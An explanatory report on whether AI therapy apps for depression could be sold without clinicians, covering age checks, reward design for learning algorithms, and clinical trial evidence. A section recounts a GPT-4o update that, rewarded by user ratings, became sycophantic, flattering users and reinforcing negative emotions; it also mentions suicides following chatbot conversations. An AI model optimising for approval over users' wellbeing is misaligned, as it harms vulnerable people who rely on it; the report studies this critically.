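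The maker could take the decision away from the user by having the app give the PHQ-9 before treatment and lock if the score is too high. But Ruth could retake the questionnaire with milder answers. The app would also be judging how ill she is, which is part of what the label was supposed to let her do herself.

### Age and identity

According to the FDA's minutes, the committee wanted identity controls. These would also have to check age, and a standard check that a user is 18 wouldn't be enough, because the hypothetical program was for adults aged 22 and over. The age limit would also exclude people aged 18 to 21. In a US survey cited by Stamatis and colleagues, more than 22% of that group had used generative AI for mental health advice, compared with 13% of adolescents and young adults overall.

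Asking for a date of birth keeps out only ineligible users who answer honestly. Scanning an identity document is a stronger check, and a code from the clinician who made the diagnosis could confirm both age and illness. But getting the code would require the appointment that over-the-counter sale was supposed to make unnecessary. None of these checks shows who is using the app on a shared phone a week later, so the app would need to repeat them.

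Strong checks may also drive away the people the software is for. In survey results Coder cited, nearly 70% of respondents said they used digital tools because it felt more comfortable than speaking to someone directly. Many of them may not want to upload a passport first. A teenager turned away by the app can open a general chatbot instead, which can be dangerous. Coder listed four lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with ChatGPT or Character.AI's chatbots. Three of the people who died were under 18.

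### Whether refusing authorisation reduces use

Zuckerman opposes over-the-counter treatment for major depression because, if it fails, users may turn to alcohol or drugs with nobody monitoring them. She also doubts that the FDA has enough staff to regulate all these chatbots, or even to make sure that wellness products aren't treating people. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted therapy chatbots placed in the highest-risk class by default. AGG's *Paranoid Android* reports that clinicians who wrote to the FDA after the meeting generally opposed using AI as a substitute for a licensed professional, and that most commenters who mentioned better access made it conditional on safeguards.

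Joe Braidwood, the founder of the therapy chatbot Yara AI, came to agree with the critics and closed it in late 2025, even though the company had trained it with help from mental health experts. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes him as saying that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." His judgement counts against the claim that a purpose-built chatbot is the safe alternative, although it is only one founder's opinion.

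Supporters of access reply that refusing to authorise these products won't stop people from using AI. Stephan said that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back". The withdrawal of Ash from the UK offers a rough test of this claim. Stamatis and colleagues invited 7,415 former users to a survey, and 393 responded. Of those, 27% now relied mainly on general-purpose AI for support, while 26% had no support. Only 5% relied mainly on the NHS and 8% on a private therapist.

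These results support only part of the reply. Few people moved to human care, as supporters would expect. But only about 40% of respondents reported using a general chatbot for support, so the withdrawal probably did reduce the use of AI. It is less certain whether this hurt respondents. Of those who had sought no support, 81% said their access had become worse, but the survey didn't measure crises or symptoms.

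The sample is also weak, because only 5.3% of those invited responded, and they had typically used Ash for ten sessions, compared with two for those who didn't respond. All but one of the authors worked for Slingshot. Some of the distress that users described may have come from losing Ash abruptly. Regulators and makers could reduce that distress without leaving a product on the market. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, recommend advance notice and, for users at high risk, a slower wind-down and earlier referral to human services.

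Authorising a purpose-built app might not draw many people away from ChatGPT either. Among former Ash users who had turned to general chatbots, 78% gave instant access as a reason and 74% gave cost, while only 18% said the chatbot felt more helpful than the alternatives. Ash was free, but a company that has to pay for clinical trials, self-selection studies and identity checks would struggle to offer its app for free.

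## Whether the software learns the right thing from user responses

All four views assume that when Ruth's app changes her treatment, the change is more likely to help than to harm. That depends on what the app learns from. Software that adjusts itself needs a measure of success, and it will learn to improve whatever measure its maker chose, even one that has little to do with Ruth's depression.

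### How software chooses the next step

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries options, records what follows and gradually favours the options that worked. "Learning" here means only updating statistical estimates. The state is the information the software has when it chooses, such as Ruth's latest PHQ-9 score and her unfinished exercises, and the action is the option it picks. The reward is a number the software receives afterwards and tries to maximise on average.

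The simplest version is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to spend some coins finding out which one pays best, which leaves fewer to play on that machine. Software choosing between exercises faces the same trade-off. It can permanently drop a good exercise after an unlucky start if it always repeats whatever has worked best so far, but if it keeps experimenting, many users get the worse exercise. A contextual bandit also takes the state into account, so it can learn that one exercise suits people who sleep badly and another suits everyone else.

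Thompson sampling is a common way to strike the balance. Suppose 20 users with records like Ruth's each try one of two exercises and give it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Ten listen to a relaxation recording, and eight of them give it a thumbs up. The other ten plan an activity, and five of them give it a thumbs up.

For each exercise, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the true success rate. If it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures the distribution is Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1), with a mean of (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Relaxation therefore has Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, and planning has Beta(6, 6), with a mean of 0.50. When Ruth opens the app, the algorithm draws one random number from each distribution and offers the exercise with the higher number. Draws of 0.72 for relaxation and 0.55 for planning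 would give her relaxation, while draws of 0.61 and 0.66 would give her planning. Because the distributions overlap, the algorithm still offers planning about 9% of the time. As responses accumulate, the distributions narrow and the algorithm offers the weaker exercise less often.

Now suppose the developer rewards the algorithm when symptoms improve. Two weeks later the same 20 people fill in the PHQ-9, and the app counts a success if the score has fallen by at least three points. That happens for three of the people who relaxed and six of those who planned an activity.

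| Reward | Relaxation | Activity planning | What the next user probably gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up after the session | 8 of 10 (mean 0.75) | 5 of 10 (mean 0.50) | Relaxation, with 91% probability |
| PHQ-9 score down by 3 or more | 3 of 10 (mean 0.33) | 6 of 10 (mean 0.58) | Activity planning, with 90% probability |

Both rows have the same users, sessions and algorithm but different rewards. The numbers are invented, but the conflict is plausible because relaxation feels pleasant at once, while planning an outing is hard for someone who is depressed. Developers also have a practical reason to prefer thumbs ratings, which arrive within seconds, while a PHQ-9 score takes two weeks.

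### When the reward is approval

OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company trains its models by scoring their responses against several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

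The company believes the ratings helped weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It made other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. A small number of users tested the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

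A therapy app trained this way might agree with Ruth that her neighbour doesn't really want to go for a walk. She might well give that reply a thumbs up, which would count as a success in a trial that asked users whether they liked the app. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be a reasonable goal for a general chatbot, but it isn't enough for a treatment, since someone can be satisfied for months with an app that leaves them just as depressed.

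Developers may also be tempted to reward software for engagement, such as when patients finish sessions or write long answers. In *Dynamic Personalized Optimization*, Rim (2026) suggests that software could predict the feedback each piece of content would get, such as a game score or the patient's reported feelings, and choose the content with the best prediction. Rim, who works for a company in Seoul, assumes that feedback is a valid measure of benefit. He cites research linking engagement with better outcomes but concedes that engagement may not fully capture them. Recovery could also partly explain the engagement, because people who are recovering have more energy to use an app. Rim also proposes predicting the patient's measured condition instead, which avoids this problem, but the data take longer to collect.

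In a small experiment with students practising therapy skills, greater engagement did not always come with greater perceived benefit. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomly varied the review activity after each practice over five weeks. Without AI feedback, students wrote significantly more when asked to reflect on particular remarks than when asked about the session as a whole, but they didn't rate the activity as more useful for learning. Their ratings were an estimated 0.55 points lower on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −2.18 to 1.08). Reflecting on particular remarks with AI feedback increased both writing and ratings. An algorithm rewarded for the amount of writing would have counted both versions as improvements.

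### Noise, recovery and missing answers

A PHQ-9 score is closer to what Ruth cares about than a thumbs up, but it can still be misleading. Suppose her depression isn't changing, but bad nights and good weekends make her scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Her score would fall by two points or more about 30% of the time, and by three or more about 19% of the time. On that assumption, roughly two of every ten people in the example would count as successes without any real improvement.

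If an app switches exercises whenever Ruth's score rises by two points or more, this noise alone will trigger three or four switches in six months of fortnightly questionnaires. Each switch will also seem to work, because a score that has just jumped is probably above her average, and the next one will be about 1.7 points lower on average, whichever exercise she gets. The app will then wrongly attribute the drop to the new exercise.

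Pooling many users' data reduces the noise, but ten responses to each exercise are too few to show which works better. If both exercises helped half of the people who tried them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in 26% of such comparisons. The app in the example could be steering nine users in ten towards activity planning even though it works no better than the other exercise.

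Natural recovery can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. People tend to download a depression app when they feel especially bad, and many would improve somewhat without it. A control group shows how much people improve without the treatment. In a large trial of walking prompts, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,463 Fitbit users, some of whom received no prompts from the study. In the first month, the group without prompts walked 390 more steps a day than before they enrolled. The group whose prompts came from a learning algorithm walked 676 more, so less than half of their improvement could be attributed to the algorithm.

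If the app chooses at random between exercises at the same stage of treatment, natural recovery does little to distort the comparison, because it raises the success rates of both. But if everyone gets written exercises in the first month and behavioural activation in the second, the app will count recovery that was already under way as an effect of behavioural activation.

Missing answers can be more dangerous because they may make a harmful exercise look good. Suppose 100 people try a gentle exercise, 60 improve, and everyone completes the next questionnaire. Another 100 try a demanding exercise and 50 improve, but 30 of the others feel so discouraged that they delete the app. The app records 50 successes among 70 answers, or 71%, and starts recommending the demanding exercise more often. Counting a missed questionnaire as a failure would be safer, although it would underrate an exercise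 whose users leave because they have recovered.

Missing data is a serious problem. Only 7,711 of the people in the Fitbit trial met the conditions for its main analysis, and Lee and colleagues found that the data wasn't missing completely at random. In the trial with therapy students, participants rated only 91 of 171 practices.

### What the trials have found

Most experiments with learning algorithms involve just-in-time adaptive interventions, which use data from phones or sensors to offer support when a person seems to need it or is likely to respond. Many of these interventions prompt people to exercise. A badly chosen prompt results in only an unwanted notification, so these studies provide more evidence about whether software can learn than about the risks of letting it choose a treatment.

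Researchers often test prompts in micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person many times rather than once, as an ordinary trial does. Each time, the software decides at random whether to send the participant a prompt, and researchers compare what people do shortly afterwards. This shows whether prompts work better at certain times and whether people begin to ignore them. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes an early example, HeartSteps. The first version combined a wrist tracker with a phone app that suggested short walks and breaks from sitting, and researchers tested it on sedentary adults for six weeks. A trial of a later version ran for a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analysed data from only ten participants in that trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing.

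Trials of software that prompts people to be active have had mixed results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 review, found that walking increased soon after a prompt in four micro-randomised trials, while three trials found no change. The average gain in four conventional trials was 534 steps a day, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −79 to 1,147, so the average effect could be zero.

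In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Twice a day, a bandit algorithm used Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt. Its inputs included the time of day, recent brushing, the number of recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing quality, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush and adjusted for the estimated effect of a prompt on later behaviour. Without that adjustment, the algorithm would not account for the possibility that today's prompt makes tomorrow's more annoying.

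The researchers then checked whether the benefits the algorithm had found could be due to chance. They built a simulation from the data of the 72 people with usable records, removed any benefit of prompting in a given situation, and reran the algorithm 500 times. If the real trial looked like these reruns, the apparent benefit was probably chance. The algorithm had learned that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, and this result stood out from the reruns. It also seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who had brushed poorly and received more prompts, but that result looked just like the reruns.

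Oralytics used one set of estimates for all its participants. In the simulation this worked slightly better than learning separately about each person, even though people differed and the algorithm made 140 decisions for each. Ruth's app gets about 26 PHQ-9 scores a year, too few to learn much about her as an individual, so most of its choices for her would have to be based on other people's responses.

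A harder test is whether a learning algorithm works better than random choice. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a 24-week trial of this in 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% among people whose text messages were chosen by the algorithm, by 1.6% among those whose messages were chosen at random, and by 3.9% in a control group that was asked only about mood. However, the algorithm left out the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24% in the random group, so some of its advantage may have come from sending more messages.

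The Fitbit trial removed that difference by sending one prompt a day to everyone outside the control group. The algorithm chose each prompt's theme from six options and its time of day from two, and its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the person's usual level. In the first month, its users gained 218 more steps a day than people who received random prompts. In the second month, the advantage shrank to 147 steps and was no longer statistically significant. None of the trial's four primary comparisons was statistically significant. Prompts matched to each person's survey answers about what kept them from exercising did no better than random ones.

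That trial gives another reason to distrust ratings. In the control group, 49% of those who answered the final survey said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, although the study had sent them none. They may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary reminders.

### An algorithm that rationed therapists' time

The best-known trial of a learning algorithm in psychological treatment involved patients with chronic back pain. The algorithm adjusted how much of a therapist's time each patient got, not which exercises they did. Between 2017 and 2020, John Piette of the University of Michigan and colleagues offered 278 patients in the US veterans' health system ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. The standard group was offered ten 45-minute phone sessions. The other patients reported how they were doing in daily automated calls, and each week the algorithm recommended a 45-minute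 session, a 15-minute session or a recorded message from the therapist.

After three months, patients in the algorithm's group scored 0.72 points lower on a 24-point disability scale than those in standard therapy (95% confidence interval, 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than standard therapy. After six months, 37% of the algorithm's group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group, according to the trial's abstract, which Neuroscience News reproduced. The program used less than half as much therapist time. University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* reports that 82% of patients in the algorithm's group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those offered standard therapy.

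These are good results for the program as a whole, but they don't show that the learning mattered, because no group got the same mixture of long sessions, short sessions and messages assigned by a fixed rule or at random. The daily calls may have helped, or patients may have preferred shorter sessions. A newer trial in veterans makes the second explanation more likely. ReachMD's *Self-Directed CBT-CP Outperformed Clinician-Delivered CBT in VHA Trial* (2026) reports that patients in a self-directed pain program completed more of their expected sessions and had less interference from pain than those treated by clinicians.

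The trial plan in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) is still a useful model for choosing a reward. The researchers planned to use pedometer step counts as the reward, because walking more is a direct aim of the therapy and is easier to measure objectively than pain. They also planned to test afterwards whether combining steps and symptoms would have made a better reward.

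Together, the trials give the maker of Ruth's app little reason to assume a program that learns will work better than a well-designed fixed one. To find out, the maker would have to compare the two directly, using symptoms as the outcome.

### Limits on adjustment

If the maker does use a learning algorithm, the first control is to let it choose only from actions that experts have approved. In the Fitbit trial, the approved set was about 155 messages. Behavioural scientists wrote most of them and checked the rest, which LLMs wrote. For Ruth, the set could be a dozen exercises. If an LLM writes the replies, this control covers only their topic, as with a clinician's plan.

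Another safeguard is to limit experiments on people at risk. A bandit algorithm deliberately gives some users an option estimated to be worse, which is hard to justify for someone who may be suicidal. Piette and colleagues planned to exclude people who were suicidal or scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9. An app could apply the same rule during treatment: as soon as a user meets either criterion, it would stop randomizing their treatment and offer standard treatment and human help instead. The algorithm would then learn nothing about the people who are most ill, so its choices for everyone else shouldn't be extended to them later.

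The maker should also set how much evidence the app needs before it changes its preferred exercise. In the example, the probability that activity planning reduced symptoms more often was 90% after ten responses to each exercise. If the same proportions held after 20 responses to each, it would be about 97%. A maker could require 95%, but an app that checks every day is more likely to reach that threshold by luck, so the maker should fix the check dates in advance. For an individual, the app could ignore changes of less than five points. With the variation assumed earlier, a drop of at least five points would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

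Limiting the size of each treatment change reduces the harm when the evidence is misleading. Insulin software does this by capping the percentage change in dose. A therapy app can't do that, but it can change one thing at a time, such as the exercise or the number of weekly sessions. This also makes it easier to tell which change made a difference.

Developers have tested some of these limits in practice. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a trial of prompts to reduce cannabis use. Staff or software checked that the number of prompts and the probability of sending one stayed between set minimums and maximums. Neither check ever found a problem. Ordinary engineering faults caused more trouble. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and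 participants' phones used a prompt schedule stored in advance. In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the change did not reach the algorithm, and one person received the option meant for another.

When other parts of these systems failed, the software defaulted to sending a prompt with 50% probability. That is acceptable for toothbrushing reminders, but a therapy app shouldn't choose treatments at random. It needs a default that has worked in a trial, such as a standard course of behavioural activation, and it should return to that default when data stop arriving or when a new choice makes the user worse. The system should also have a way to follow up when a user stops responding. Under the plan for the pain trial, a researcher would call any patient who missed more than half of the daily calls over two weeks. In the simulations behind that plan, patients with missing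 data moved to cheaper forms of care more slowly.

Even with all these limits, an app can keep adjusting a treatment that will never work. *The Agile Stage Model* (Seidman, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write down a target, a starting measurement, an action, a date for reassessment and a rule for responding to the result. For Ruth, the target might be a score below 10, starting from 16, with a reassessment every six weeks. The response rule has to set how many failed attempts are enough to bring in a human. The FDA asked its advisers when human intervention might be needed with devices that diagnose and treat without a clinician, but it didn't suggest a number.

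A calculation with invented figures shows why the number should be small. Suppose 5% of the app's users have an undiagnosed thyroid problem. Each new exercise helps 60% of the users who have only depression but 10% of those with the thyroid problem, and the results of successive exercises are independent. The probability that a user has a thyroid problem is 11% after one failure, 21% after two and 37% after three. Repeated failure is therefore evidence that the diagnosis is wrong as well as the exercise. An algorithm that can choose only among exercises cannot act on that evidence, so the maker has to write the rule that sends Ruth for a blood test. The plan for the pain trial included a rule of this kind. If a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row, the program would recommend two hour-long sessions with a therapist, whatever the algorithm chose.

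## Whether treatment works without human support

Even if Ruth's app learns the right things from her answers, it may still depend on people in the background. In the pain trial, the plan was for a researcher to call patients who stopped responding. In other trials, staff read users' messages, or a therapist wrote to each user once a week. If a company sells the software without those people, its customers get a version that nobody has tested.

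Human support can mean guidance or monitoring. Guidance helps the user through the treatment, usually with encouragement and comments on exercises. Monitoring means watching for danger or bad advice and stepping in when either appears. A program could work well without guidance and still need monitoring, so a trial that removes one is little evidence about whether the other is needed.

### The Therabot trial

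The best-known test of generative AI therapy is the trial of Jacobson's Dartmouth chatbot, Therabot. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, used online advertisements to recruit 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

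Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, Therabot users' symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Each improvement was significantly larger than among people on the waiting list. Almost three-quarters of the users were receiving no other treatment. Users sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with the software about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

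None of the participants used the software unsupervised. Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored all messages in near real time. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If safety concerns arose at the same rate among 100,000 users, staff would have to step in about 14,000 times.

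Some of those 15 cases might have ended well without staff, because Therabot also showed users a button for calling a crisis line. The trial can't show whether they would have, since staff acted each time. Michael Heinz, its first author, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeated the researchers' warning about use without clinicians in July 2026, when more trials were finishing or about to start.

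### What a waiting list adds

The 51% figure overstates Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points among users and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, according to the trial's abstract in *NEJM AI*. A little over half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the software.

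Even the remaining 3.7 points may overstate the treatment's effect. People who have been promised treatment in two months may put off looking for help elsewhere, and so improve less than they otherwise would. Users expect to feel better and know which group they are in when they fill in the questionnaires, which may bias their answers.

Software can also look effective because people on the waiting list got worse. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomised 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. Over 12 weeks, anxiety scores fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by 1.2 on the waiting list, so more than half of the gap came from the waiting-list group getting worse. Kai's advantage over group therapy is hard to interpret because anxiety rose by 1.2 points there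 too, making group therapy a weak comparison. Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 fell within the trial period and may explain part of the rise.

Kai's users also had human backup from licensed clinicians, who reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. Three months after treatment, when 64% of participants were still responding, Kai's users remained less anxious than both other groups, but their depression scores were not significantly lower than the therapy group's. The same team's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports similar results for 995 students, apparently from the same trial.

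A sham control accounts for the effect of expectation by giving people something that looks like the treatment and takes as long but lacks the part that is supposed to work. In the trial of Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, users of a sham app improved by about 7 points on a 60-point depression scale, and users of the real app improved by about 9. Without the sham group, a reader might have credited the app with all 9 points.

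A sham chatbot is harder to build because friendly conversation may be part of what helps. Researchers can instead use an active control, a real alternative such as a workbook or a general chatbot. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, compared a chatbot that teaches mindfulness with a general chatbot and a website, but they had only 45 students and say the results do not establish clinical efficacy. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, split 60 Afghan women between plain GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen empathetically, and a waiting list. Pooling trials that use active controls with trials that use waiting lists is risky, because a chatbot that outperforms a waiting list may not outperform a workbook. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents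 (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that earlier reviews have often mixed the two kinds of comparison.

### Trials with less human involvement

Three trials come closer to how Ruth uses her app. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic Care, a therapy app made by the lead author's employer. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatMind, which helps users find small steps towards solving a problem. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) tested Mindsurf, which combines a chatbot with a mood diary and exercises.

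| | Limbic Care | ChatMind | Mindsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild distress |
| Length | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Comparison | Digital workbook with the same lessons | ChatGPT, or no treatment | Access to the app after six months |
| Human involvement | None in the treatment; researchers read weekly health reports | None; the app referred users in crisis to helplines | Professionals reviewed a sample of chats; company followed up some flagged ones |
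| Completed the last survey | 83% in both groups | 60–65% in each group | 82% |
| Extra fall in depression score | None | 2.7 points against no treatment, 0.2 against ChatGPT | About 1.5 points |
| Harms | 37% reported a health problem, against 38% with the workbook; none serious | None reported | Severe symptoms less common than in the control group |

Limbic Care's null result is the most informative. Its users spent an average of 61 minutes in the app, compared with 16 minutes for the workbook group, yet depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups. By week six, any true difference between the groups was probably under one point. The extra engagement brought no measurable relief, which is another reason not to reward an algorithm for it. People who chose the app's guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

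Equal results could mean that both products worked or that neither did. Without an untreated or sham group, McFadyen and colleagues couldn't rule out natural recovery, although they note that the improvement was larger than is usual among people on waiting lists. They planned the study as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is no more than slightly worse than another, but analysed it as a test of whether the app was better.

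ChatMind, a purpose-built chatbot, showed no sign of an advantage over ChatGPT, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse. Only 39% of ChatMind users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The paper is inconsistent about dropout, since one table counts 66% of the ChatMind group as having dropped out.

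Mindsurf provides the best evidence that software can help with little human involvement. The benefit lasted for six months, though only about 10% of the women were still using the app by then. Extending access from three months to six increased use but brought no further improvement. Perhaps the women had learned habits they could keep up by themselves. Access to the app also made them 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month, but Angelucci and colleagues concluded that this didn't explain most of the gains. The women in the control group knew they were waiting for the app, a weakness the trial shares with other waiting-list studies.

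Severe depression was about a quarter less common (2.7 percentage points) among women with access to Mindsurf. That is reassuring, but the app could still have harmed some women. If it moved five women in every hundred out of severe depression and two others into it, the total would still fall by three. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to look for such cases.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* also detected no effect from the chatbot Wysa among NHS patients waiting for therapy. Average depression scores fell by 2.6 points over 12 weeks both with Wysa and without it. The researchers lost touch with 30 of the 76 patients, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

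Average scores can also improve when many people don't respond to a treatment. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of Ash, which is made by Hull's employer. Average depression and anxiety scores fell substantially within ten weeks, but 57% of users belonged to a group the researchers classed as non-responding. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the other users' improvement was due to Ash.

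### Guided and unguided internet therapy

No published trial has compared a therapy chatbot with and without human support. Researchers have made that comparison many times with older internet programs, which deliver fixed lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The human support in these programs can be modest. In the trial examined in *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, final-term psychology students sent each participant weekly feedback and answered questions within 24 hours.

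*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki et al., 2021) combined individual patient data from 36 trials with published results from three more to compare guided and unguided programs among people with similar symptoms. Guided users scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment (95% confidence interval, 0.2 to 1.4), but the two groups did not differ significantly after six or twelve months. Both kinds of program worked better than the control conditions.

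The benefit of guidance depended mainly on how depressed people were at the start. Guidance made little difference to people with PHQ-9 scores between 5 and 9, but helped those who scored above 9 more. Ruth started at 16, so she would probably do better with guidance. This fits the cut-off of 10 that Goodman suggested for over-the-counter software.

Human guidance may work mostly by keeping people engaged in treatment. Patricia Areán told the FDA's advisers that participants engage more when a trial includes some human contact. A chatbot might provide some of the same encouragement, but in the Limbic Care trial extra use didn't reduce symptoms.

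Some people get worse while using unguided programs. In an earlier analysis of 13 trials, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) found that 5.8% of people using self-guided internet CBT had deteriorated significantly by the end of treatment, compared with 9.1% in control groups. Unguided programs therefore seem to prevent more deterioration than they cause, but there is no clinician to notice when a user does get worse. The programs in these trials were also scripted, so their safety record doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes its own replies.

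The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates digital health products, found self-guided tools clinically effective for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who are getting no other treatment, and expected the tools to save money overall. PHTI's Caroline Pearson told the FDA's advisers that tools combining software with human care were also effective but increased spending. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, objected that many of the studies used waiting lists or other inactive controls. Pearson agreed that the concern was valid and said PHTI had separated its results by type of control. These conclusions support offering self-guided tools to people with milder symptoms and no other care, but don't show that monitoring is unnecessary.

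### A trial that would answer the question

To find out whether Ruth's app needs monitoring, researchers would have to randomise people to use it with or without clinicians who read the conversations and step in when necessary. Everything else would stay the same, including the prompts, the crisis button and the version of the underlying model. A third group would get a sham app or a workbook, because otherwise similar results in the first two groups could mean either that both versions worked or that neither did.

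Researchers can't prove that two versions work equally well, so they set a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept. A margin of 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues cite as the commonly accepted smallest important change on the PHQ-9, would be too large. ChatMind's advantage over no treatment was 2.7 points, so an unmonitored version could lose all of it and still pass. If the monitored app beat the sham by 2 points, a margin of 1 point would require the unmonitored version to keep at least half of that benefit.

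The unmonitored version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the margin is *M*, the true difference is *d* and the scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the trial needs about 2*σ*²(1.96 + 1.28)²/(*M* − *d*)² people in each group to give that version a 90% chance of passing. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 points, and its last column also assumes that monitoring helps as much as guidance did in the 2021 analysis.

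| Margin | People per group if monitoring makes no difference | People per group if monitoring lowers scores by 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 526 | 13,135 |
| 1.5 points | 234 | 1,073 |
| 2 points | 132 | 365 |

A company could make its trial much cheaper by choosing a looser margin, so regulators should agree the margin before the trial starts. A careless trial is also more likely to pass, because if most people in both groups stop using the app after a week, monitoring can make little difference and the groups will look alike. Researchers should report results for people who kept using the app as well as for everyone randomised, and should check whether the conclusion holds if they assume that unmonitored users with missing data did badly.

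Average scores wouldn't reveal rare harms. If 6% of monitored users deteriorated, a trial would need about 1,300 people per group to rule out an increase of three percentage points. If one in 500 attempted suicide, it would need about 10,500 people per group to rule out a doubling.

Both groups would also need a rescue procedure that doesn't depend on the software. A separate team could collect PHQ-9 scores every week and phone anyone who reported suicidal thoughts, got much worse or stopped answering. The team would record whether the app had already called for help, to measure how often it failed to do so.

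But rescue is itself a form of human support. Suppose Ruth's score rises to 22, the team finds her a therapist, and she ends the trial at 9. If the researchers looked only at final scores, they would count her as a success for unmonitored software. They should count her as a treatment failure from the moment of the rescue. Even then, the trial would test the app with a safety net that customers may not have.

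### Testing on people at risk

A weaker safety net would make the trial more realistic but harder to defend. Researchers who learn that a participant is suicidal can't just observe whether the software responds adequately. They also can't avoid the problem by not monitoring participants, because they would know that some were likely to be in danger.

Most researchers exclude people at risk of self-harm or suicide. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal. This protects participants, but it means that finding no serious harm is little evidence of safety for the people who most need monitoring.

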